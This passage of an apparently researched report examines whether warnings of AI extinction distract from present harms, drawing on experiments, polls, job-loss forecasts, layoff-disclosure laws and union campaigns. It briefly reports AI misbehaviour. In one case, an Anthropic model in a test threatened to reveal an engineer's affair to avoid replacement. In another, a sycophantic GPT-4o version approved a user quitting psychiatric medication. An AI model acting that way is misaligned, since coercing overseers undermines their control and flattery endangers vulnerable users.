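The average score did not change on a combined measure of whether AI will replace human work. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, and found that the result was about seven times as likely if the packet had no effect as if it had one. This is only limited evidence that alarm about catastrophe leaves concern about jobs unchanged, because most of the six questions behind the measure are not about job loss. They cover, for instance, whether AI will be as good as human doctors in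 10 to 20 years and whether people would want it to teach children.

Only one of the six concerns whether AI will put human experts out of work. The share of participants who thought so rose by about nine percentage points after the Doomsday packet, in the direction mobilisation predicts. Hou and colleagues rightly classed this result as inconclusive, since the study had fewer than 100 participants and 13 outcomes.

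The researchers compared the Doomsday group's answers before and after reading. Because they assigned the reading packets at random, their raw figures also allow a better comparison between the Doomsday group and the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI.

| Average change after reading | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society (higher is more positive) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
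| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Fear of losing control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| AI will replace human work (six questions) | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| AI will put human experts out of work | +0.09 | −0.03 to +0.04 |

The third row shows why the comparison is useful. Fear of losing control seems to have fallen slightly after people read about catastrophe, but Hou and colleagues asked more extreme questions afterward, such as whether humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among those who had read the Doomsday packet, so they had probably become more afraid relative to the others.

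The experiment is still a weak test of distraction. It had no questions about how serious job loss would be, or about AI companions or weapons. The packet also mentioned present harms, including an offensive chatbot and the spread of false information, so the warnings of catastrophe might not be the only cause of any change in concern about those harms.

### The Harvard event

An audience at Harvard University heard a longer warning on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience could ask questions.

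Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. On average, respondents put the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded at about 51% before the event and 57% after. Agreement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

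Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. After an hour of discussion, 54 of the 89 participants still gave the same answer as before. The survey offered only seven ranges, so some of them may have changed their minds too little to select a different one.

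This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after an hour on another topic. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at roughly even odds or higher. About half of the 180 or so attendees are missing from the matched results. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is an author of the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

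A more basic limitation for the distraction claim is that the survey had no question about present harms. Newcomers who left more frightened of extinction could have become more worried about their jobs, less worried, or neither. Two extra questions on each form would have given at least a first indication.

### A test of repeated warnings

Message tests such as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compare how strongly different dangers move people. A test for distraction would instead measure people's concern about one danger after they have read about another. To find out whether distraction builds up, researchers would have to repeat the warnings for weeks.

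Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to four groups, each given a different mix of news, and pay them to read four short news stories three times a week for two months.

| Group | Stories in each batch |
|---|---|
| Other news | Four on subjects other than AI |
| Present harms | Two on present harms from AI, two on other subjects |
| Warnings added | Two on present harms, two on extinction |
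| Warnings instead | Two on extinction, two on other subjects |

Comparing "warnings added" with "present harms" would show whether extinction stories weaken concern about present harms when people read just as much about those harms. Comparing "warnings instead" with "present harms" would show what happens when an editor replaces stories about present harms with extinction stories. If people in "warnings instead" became more concerned about present harms than people who read no AI news, that would be good evidence of mobilisation.

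The researchers should ask about job loss, AI companions and autonomous weapons separately, before the two months, during them and a month afterwards. Because ratings alone would not be enough, participants could also divide a small donation among charities working on different dangers, which forces them to choose. They could browse a page of unread articles, to show what attracts their attention, and decide whether to sign petitions for specific bills. Asking how much they trust warnings on each subject would help to distinguish discrediting from crowding out.

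Researchers would also need to state in advance how large a fall in concern would matter, because that determines how precise the estimate must be, and halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many participants. People who find the extinction stories upsetting or ridiculous might drop out, which would distort the results unless the researchers followed them up.

Editors and legislative staff would need a separate experiment. Researchers could brief half of them on extinction risk and the other half on an unrelated subject, then ask each person to choose five stories or hearings from a list of 20. Because participants could choose only five, they could not rate everything as important.

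## Polls and message tests on which AI dangers move people

Polls show which AI dangers people already worry about, and message tests show which warnings they find most persuasive. Unlike the experiments, neither can show how a warning changes someone's mind. But campaigners use both to decide what to talk about, so the results can affect how much attention present harms receive.

### The Seismic message test

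The Seismic Foundation wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI. In October 2025 it tested which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the test, which used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

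Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, usually alongside different messages. A message scores about zero if people pick it as the most compelling as often as the least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest theme "across all demographics", but it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in their breakdown.

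Forced choices stop respondents from calling everything extremely important, but they measure only relative appeal. A person who is terrified of extinction but slightly more afraid of losing a job would pick the jobs message. So would a person who barely cares about either but cares slightly more about jobs, and the scores would not distinguish the two.

The test also cannot show that one worry displaces another. Respondents must choose one message from each set of four, so the jobs message could gain only if another message lost.

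The ranking also mixes present and long-term dangers. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, scored higher than those about inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues think worry about global security raised the weapons scores. People may respond more to how easily they can picture a danger than to when it would happen.

### Concern in five countries and searches for regulation

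In June 2025 Seismic also surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% worried about their child making friends with an AI, and 69% about their child having a romance with one.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI. Concern about jobs and relationships is about as high, yet existential risk came last in the message test. The questions differ, and loss of control need not mean extinction. Still, the results show that a danger can worry most people and lose almost every comparison with other dangers.

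AI as a whole had low salience. Respondents ranked it below problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

The third kind of evidence is Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained rare. The Bletchley summit had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose amid news of suicides linked to chatbots.

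Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public, while stories about a present harm have. The Google Trends data fit that conclusion but can't establish it. Google Trends scales every line to the highest point on the graph instead of reporting the number of searches, so a spike in searches for "AI suicide" makes the other lines look flat. Someone who wants a law on chatbots may also never search for "AI regulation".

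The data provide no evidence of crowding out, because searches for regulation were too rare before the extinction statement to fall much after it. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide stories. If they are right, news of a present harm led a few people to look up a long-term risk.

### Present harms as a way to win support

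Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent AI catastrophes, including extinction. They recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children because these concerns can win public support. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most people favour strong rules on AI but rank other problems higher.
2. When the public isn't paying attention, lobbyists and officials largely decide policy, so campaigners have to raise AI's salience.
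3. Warnings of extinction haven't done this. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. A lost job or a harmed child is easier to imagine.
4. Laws that respond to present harms could also reduce catastrophic risk. A scandal over chatbots might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would apply to more dangerous systems too.

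The third step is partly speculative, because Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these psychological effects apply to warnings about AI. Jobs may also be a weak campaign theme. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

They compare the fourth step to the way campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy merged into environmental policy, but present the comparison as a guide to thinking and not a prediction. Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about an AI takeover. Campaigners would therefore have to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation.

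If this strategy works, donors and organisations that fear a catastrophe would pay for campaigns on jobs and children. Fear of extinction could then help people whom AI is harming now, even if it never makes the public more worried about them.

An obvious objection is that the strategy treats present harms as a means to another end, and some of the paper's wording encourages that objection. It says that recent suicides show "how ripe the public is for engagement", and that the story of a child's death strikes "an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". A bereaved parent could reasonably find this wording offensive.

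The objection also matters in practice. Campaigners who choose harms for their emotional appeal will neglect harms that lack it. Trippenbach and colleagues say that stories of AI bias may seem abstract, so a campaign that followed their advice might leave out people whom an algorithm had wrongly denied welfare. Campaigners who worry mainly about an AI takeover might also support a fund for workers who lose their jobs, but give it up first in a negotiation because it would do little to prevent a takeover. And if voters came to see child safety groups as a front for another cause, opponents could use that to discredit the groups.

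A defender can answer that an audit protects a teenager whatever its sponsors' motives, and that political coalitions often include people with different goals. Trippenbach and colleagues say they want protection from both present harms and catastrophe, and they published their reasoning. The answer is persuasive for measures that serve both purposes, but when a measure serves only one, people who work on present harms would do well to ask their allies what they would give up.

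### Sixteen worries that rise together

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, used ratings instead of forced choices. In October 2025 it asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that the average rating was above 2 ("somewhat concerned") for every problem except the suffering of AI systems.

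Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job loss was fourth, autonomous weapons sixth, superintelligence 13th and relationships with AI 15th. Most of the middle items were too close to rank reliably, so the low position of superintelligence is weaker evidence than its last place in the Seismic test.

Relationships ranked much lower here than Seismic's results might suggest. One reason may be that Clearer Thinking asked about people's bonds with AI companions in general, and gave romances between adults and chatbots as examples, while Seismic's message test and its questions to parents focused on children. This matters to campaigners because people who worry about children's relationships with chatbots may not worry about adults' relationships with them.

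People in the study who were more worried about superintelligence also tended to be more worried about job loss, AI companions and autonomous weapons. All 16 worries correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.48. A correlation of 0 means that two answers have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one.

A similar pattern appears in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which combined eight worries from another American survey into one scale. The worries included job loss, scams and treatment by a robot doctor. The scale's reliability score of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between them.

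General anxiety about AI could produce these correlations without any mobilisation. About half the variation in Clearer Thinking's 16 ratings followed a single pattern, with some people more worried about everything and others less. Some respondents may also favour the high end of any scale.

Correlations like these can hide crowding out. In an invented example, a person's general anxiety about AI (G), worry specific to extinction (E) and worry specific to jobs (J) vary equally and independently.

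Worry about extinction = G + E

Worry about job loss = G + J

The correlation between the two worries is then 0.5, close to the real average, although neither affects the other. Now suppose that each point of E takes 0.3 points away from worry about job loss:

Worry about job loss = G + J − 0.3E

This is crowding out, because of two equally anxious people, the one more afraid of extinction tends to worry less about jobs. But the correlation between the two worries is still positive, at about 0.34. In this example it would turn negative only if each point of E reduced worry about jobs by more than one point. The real correlations are therefore evidence against very strong crowding out, but milder forms remain possible.

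Clearer Thinking's data could support a better test. Participants saw the 16 problems one at a time in random order, so about half of them rated superintelligence before job loss. If thinking about superintelligence makes people worry less about jobs, those people should have rated job loss lower than the others did. Travis M. doesn't report this comparison.

The study included one experiment, in which half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence included a warning of "the end of all life on earth". Average concern across the 16 problems was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading more about all the problems, including the catastrophic one, didn't noticeably reduce overall concern.

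### What experts worry about

Experts disagree about which dangers matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and could then revise their own.

When asked which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the next five years, the experts spread their choices widely.

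| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 21.6% |

Even the top risk received only about twice the 12.5% expected if the experts had chosen at random. The list also mixes present and future dangers. Disinformation is already a problem, and the weapons category combines autonomous weapons with malware and biological weapons.

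The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, they gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance and dangerous capabilities a 12% chance. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so mass unemployment could count as one even if nobody died.

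Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, the category closest to AI companions, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest the severity scale may have missed part of what worried people. The two rankings also came from different groups, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top concerns from all 24.

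The survey undermines the idea that experts split into one camp worried about extinction and another worried about present harms. But like the Seismic test, it limited respondents' choices, so it doesn't show whether experts who chose one danger had become less worried about another.

### National polls in 2026

AI seems to have become a more prominent concern since Seismic's 2025 survey. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't be compared to measure the change. In the United States, respondents to Chapman University's annual survey of fears were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate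 change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

Small differences in wording can change such results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a neutral answer if a survey offers one. In all five, negative views of AI still outnumbered positive ones.

Polls are most useful for testing the distraction claim when the same people answer questions about several dangers. AP-NORC conducted one such poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view (Labow,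 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, raised both concerns with the Associated Press, in a story Fortune carried as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). His main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to AI, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

Respondents could call every goal important, so the AP-NORC figures are weak evidence of their priorities. "Human control" is also vague. Some people may have been thinking of an AI takeover, and others of a manager who lets software decide whom to hire.

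Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after the AP-NORC poll ended, asked more directly about extinction. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

Polls also found high concern about present harms. In May, before the year's main warnings, Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reported that 86% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 in which 71% feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The questions differ too much to prove that concern about job loss rose between the two polls, but the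 figures don't suggest that it fell.

Concern about jobs extends beyond the United States. A June report by the think tank Futurion (2026) and Seismic found that Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment. They were more worried about unemployment than people in Seismic's original five countries had been a year earlier.

### Political differences

Clearer Thinking found no link between political views and overall concern about AI in October 2025, although conservatives were slightly less worried about bias and inequality. Liberals and conservatives now differ more on extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

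If fear of extinction strongly crowded out other worries, liberals should have become less concerned about AI's other dangers, but the available figures suggest the opposite. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. This is only a rough check, because "AI's risks" include extinction and Democrats are not the same group as liberals. Opposition to President Trump's AI policy could also have made liberals more worried about all of AI's dangers.

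A better check would compare how each group's worry about job loss, AI companions and autonomous weapons changed between 2023 and 2026. If worry rose more among liberals than among conservatives, that would be consistent with mobilisation, but a general shift in attitudes to AI could also explain it.

### Where polls and experiments agree

Polls and experiments suggest that people can fear extinction and still worry about present harms. The headlines Hoes and Gilardi tested made catastrophe seem more plausible without consistently reducing concern about present harms. In the AP-NORC poll, which followed months of much stronger warnings, protecting workers was still about as popular as controlling AI. The poll had no comparison group, but together with the experiments it makes a large loss of concern unlikely.

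People also seem to want caution whatever use of AI they are asked about. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. It was stronger among people who considered AI risky, which again suggests that many people have a general attitude to AI's dangers.

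Most of the evidence on priorities comes from the Seismic test, where Americans found job loss far more compelling than extinction. A politician who neglected jobs to work on extinction risk would therefore get little encouragement from the public. If warnings of extinction are crowding present harms out of legislation, the cause is more likely to be what legislators, donors and officials consider urgent than what voters want.

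## Job loss in campaigns and legislation

Researchers were estimating how many jobs AI might take ten years before the extinction statement of 2023. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk from computerisation. People who worry about existential risk had a small part in this work. Frey and Osborne thank Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dewey for their suggestions, and Dewey later co-wrote the research agenda attached to the January 2015 letter.

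### What the 47% figure measured

Frey and Osborne asked which occupations computers could take over. With a group of machine learning researchers, they first judged 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to relate those judgements to features of each occupation, such as how much it depends on persuasion or nimble fingers, and to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations could be automated. They counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70%.

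The result covers jobs that might become technically possible to automate, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, laws and what customers will accept. Journalists often left this out and reported that robots would take almost half of all jobs. That version of the forecast has done badly, since American unemployment was only 4.2% in June 2026. But low unemployment does not refute the original estimate, because employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do, and people who lose one job may find another.

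The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn also criticised the method in a 2016 paper for the OECD, pointing out that people in the same occupation do different tasks, many of them hard to automate. Using survey data on what individual workers did, they estimated that only about 9% of jobs were at high risk.

### Company leaders' forecasts

The next forecast to attract as much attention came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that he wanted to jar the government and other AI companies into preparing for mass job loss. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since then.

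| Date | What Amodei said |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
| January 2026 | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or badly paid people |
| May 2026 | If AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive |
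| June 2026 | Large and lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", so governments should consider wage insurance and a universal basic income |

Other leaders described similar abilities more cheerfully. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and its rivals would probably have AI that could work as a mid-level engineer that year. Sam Altman has instead stressed the prosperity that new technology brings, writing that a lamplighter from the past would find today's world unimaginably rich.

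Amodei also warns of catastrophe, and he connects it to job loss. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) discusses job displacement alongside biological weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship and AI systems that develop their own goals. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have because the economy needs their work. On this view, mass job loss is a present harm that could lead to a long-term risk, a society in which most people have no power.

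The danger named in press headlines depended on the occasion. The Axios interview and its headline were about jobs. The article mentioned only in passing that Anthropic's newest model had threatened, in a test, to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The January essay covered many dangers, and the headline of Kahn's (2026) article about it, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, mentioned humanity but not jobs. Similarly, reporters covering the 2015 letters made weapons the main subject only when a separate letter was about weapons. Two articles can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a warning about jobs is more likely to make the headline when it is issued alone.

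Forecasts of job loss, like warnings of extinction, invite the suspicion that AI executives are hyping their products. Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his company's products, and he acknowledged that critics accuse people like him of "just hyping it up". The suspicion is arguably stronger for job loss because customers will pay to replace labour, unlike extinction. But Amodei also proposed a tax that would cost his own company money, with perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model going to the government.

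A wrong forecast about job loss could also discredit warnings about extinction. Both assume that AI will soon match people at most work, so if unemployment is still low in 2030, when Amodei's first forecast runs out, some readers will trust his warnings of catastrophe less. Campaigners on present harms usually fear the reverse, that failed predictions of extinction will discredit their own warnings.

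### Jobs lost so far

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with Amodei about AI's present effect on jobs. In July 2026 McCrory wrote that AI had not significantly affected the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers, and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. One reason is that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database. Arntz and colleagues had made a similar argument about earlier technology. McCrory found, however, that companies were hiring fewer young people for the most exposed jobs, and he accepted that much larger disruption was possible if AI began to automate innovation.

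Researchers told a Senate subcommittee something similar that month. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank said the figures for young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. Some of the slowdown may have started before the main generative AI models came out.

Employers' announcements are more alarming. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, cites the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which counts announced job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure is still fewer than one in every 1,000 American jobs. Employers also choose which reason to give, and one with falling sales may prefer to blame AI.

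Official projections are milder. Lichtenberg reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slower job growth through 2034 in occupations such as technical writing, data entry and customer support.

Job loss from AI is therefore probably a present harm for some of the workers whose employers blamed AI for laying them off, and for some young people who can't find a first job, but mass unemployment is still a forecast.

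### Proposals to report AI layoffs

American legislators have mostly responded by asking for information. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results.

*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) contains two arguments for the legislation. Warner said that good policy needs good data, and Hawley said that experts expected AI to raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Hawley didn't name the experts, but the numbers match Amodei's forecast from six months earlier. A company leader's warning seems to have become an argument for a law, in the way van Lente thought promises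 turn into requirements.

The announcement mentions no union, existential-risk organisation or other outside group. Three members of the House introduced their own version of the bill in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, argued for it because nobody yet knew when, how or to what extent AI would transform work. The bill was still before Congress in early December.

A second bipartisan bill, from senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. At the July hearing on the bill, experts played down the risk of mass unemployment but supported collecting better data, so a legislator can vote for such a bill without believing Amodei's forecast.

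States moved faster, partly because many already had laws requiring employers to give notice of mass layoffs. In 2025 New York began asking employers to disclose in these notices whether AI was a reason for the layoffs. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. Either AI had caused no large layoffs in the state or employers were not admitting it. But employers across the country were blaming AI for layoffs in their public announcements. An employment lawyer told Giella that without clear guidance, the disclosure checkbox would be only a formality.

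California's version came out of a union campaign. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. One, which takes effect in July 2027, requires employers to say in a layoff notice if AI "wholly or substantially" caused the displacement. The other bars them from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored both bills, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

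Newsom had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before, but this time he signed seven of nine. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, attributes the change to Newsom's expected run for president and to union leaders' statements that his decisions on the nine bills would affect their support. The cosponsors Johnson lists are all unions, including those of nurses, actors and lorry drivers.

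The AI Labor Information Act, a New York bill, would require listed companies, and others with more than 50 employees, to report every year on the jobs they eliminated, the hours they reduced and the vacancies they decided not to fill because of AI. Reporting unfilled vacancies matters because the evidence so far points to slower hiring, which layoff notices don't show. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the legislature passed the bill with support from both parties, and unions were urging the governor in late August to sign it.

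A federal bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced on 23 October 2026 would pay workers who lose their jobs as well as count them. It would raise the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from the usual 26 weeks to 52 once unemployment reached 8.5%. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) quotes Wyden on the "looming fear of AI job losses". Unemployment is now about half that level, so this part of the bill insures workers against a forecast rise in unemployment and will cost very little if Amodei is wrong.

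### The European proposal

The European Commission has been working on a Quality Jobs Act, and its vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026. The planned law has a chapter on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. The law therefore concerns people who keep their jobs more than those who lose them.

The law professors Aloisi and De Stefano support such a law in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026). Three European laws protect workers from some of these systems, but none covers every tool in ordinary employment. A system can also satisfy privacy rules while setting unreasonable targets. They want employers to bargain with workers over a system's design before installing it, and cite an OECD experiment in three German firms where consultation with workers improved job quality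 without losing the productivity gains. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) makes the same demand on behalf of Finnish unions. These arguments do not depend on further improvements in AI.

### Unions and the word "existential"

In 2023 British and international unions complained that the Bletchley summit focused too much on remote risks. American unions have since adopted some of the language used to describe those risks. When the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published its principles on AI in October 2025, the California union leader Lorena Gonzalez said that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Another AFL-CIO press release refers to "the existential risks that AI poses to workers", which apparently means the loss of jobs, rights and freedoms.

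Using the word this way gives ordinary complaints about employers some of the urgency of a warning about human survival. It also makes the word vaguer, and an opponent could reply that losing a job, however painful, is not extinction.

Most of what unions say about AI is about the present. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called AI "a right now issue" in a speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*. She described a worker who reported feeling ill to an AI system, was told to keep working or risk dismissal, and died. American unions mostly accept that AI could make work more productive and benefit society, but insist on involving workers, according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025).

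Unions don't always support attempts to slow AI down. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that union leaders rejected the moratorium on building data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders supports. Construction unions see data centres as a source of well-paid work. A campaign against job loss and a campaign against advanced AI can therefore have opposing goals, even when supporters of both distrust the same companies.

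Unions and groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk have cooperated at least once. In spring 2026 unions and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, led 40 organisations in asking Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law. The signatories listed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) include Encode AI, which had backed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress, a step that required little of it. The letter doesn't mention extinction, but both sides had something to gain from it because it objects to federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Those attempts would threaten state laws on catastrophic risk as well as those on layoffs.

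### How far the warnings helped or hurt

Proposals on AI and work multiplied between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026, while warnings of catastrophe also grew louder, and candidates of both parties talked about jobs before the midterm elections. This record doesn't fit strong crowding out. In November Mollick feared that nobody would be able to discuss anything except extinction, but so far people are still discussing job loss.

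The case for mobilisation is mixed. The main pressure for the California laws came from unions, which had been demanding such rules since before the warnings of September 2026. But Gonzalez said that Newsom was catching up with "the overwhelming sentiment of the American people on AI", and fear of a takeover may have contributed to that sentiment. Hawley's use of figures that match Amodei's is a clearer link, but Amodei's figures were a forecast about jobs and could have influenced Hawley even if Amodei had never mentioned catastrophe. Amodei's belief that AI will become extremely capable seems to have done more to advance the issue of job loss than fear of extinction has.

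Bernie Sanders's warnings about AI shifted in 2026 from job loss towards human extinction. At a press conference with union leaders in April, he accused the world's richest people of wanting to replace human workers (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). By early December he was calling AI a national emergency and citing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). He still listed job security among the dangers (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). Anger about jobs may have given him an audience for his warning about extinction. He plans to reintroduce a bill in 2027 that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If he spends less time on workers' bills as a result, that would be a small case of crowding out.

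The proposals are modest. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) notes that many of the recent bills in Congress would create training programmes, and the layoff rules mainly require reports. None of the American measures described here encourages companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, as Mollick had asked. Warnings of extinction probably do not explain this. Business groups oppose even a duty to disclose layoffs, economists disagree about how much job loss AI has caused, and senators from opposing parties find it easier to agree on collecting data than on telling employers how to use AI.

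## AI companions in lawsuits and legislation

Governments paid little attention to AI companions in 2023. By late 2026, New York and California had passed laws on them, federal regulators had opened an inquiry, and families and states had filed more than 20 lawsuits over harm from chatbots. People were also warning of extinction from AI during this period, which makes it a useful test of whether such warnings draw attention away from a present harm.

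### What companions do and why people fear dependence

*Companion Chatbots* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, describes how AI companions from companies such as Replika and Character.AI hold people's attention. A companion may have a human-looking avatar and remember what its user has said, and some companies charge extra for intimacy. Training also tends to make chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they agree with whatever a user says. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had reportedly approved of a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication.

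The fear is that lonely people will depend on an AI companion and withdraw from people who could help them. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the committee that companions also don't teach young people to handle conflict and other points of view. In one Texas case, an autistic teenager lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family after a chatbot became his only confidant.

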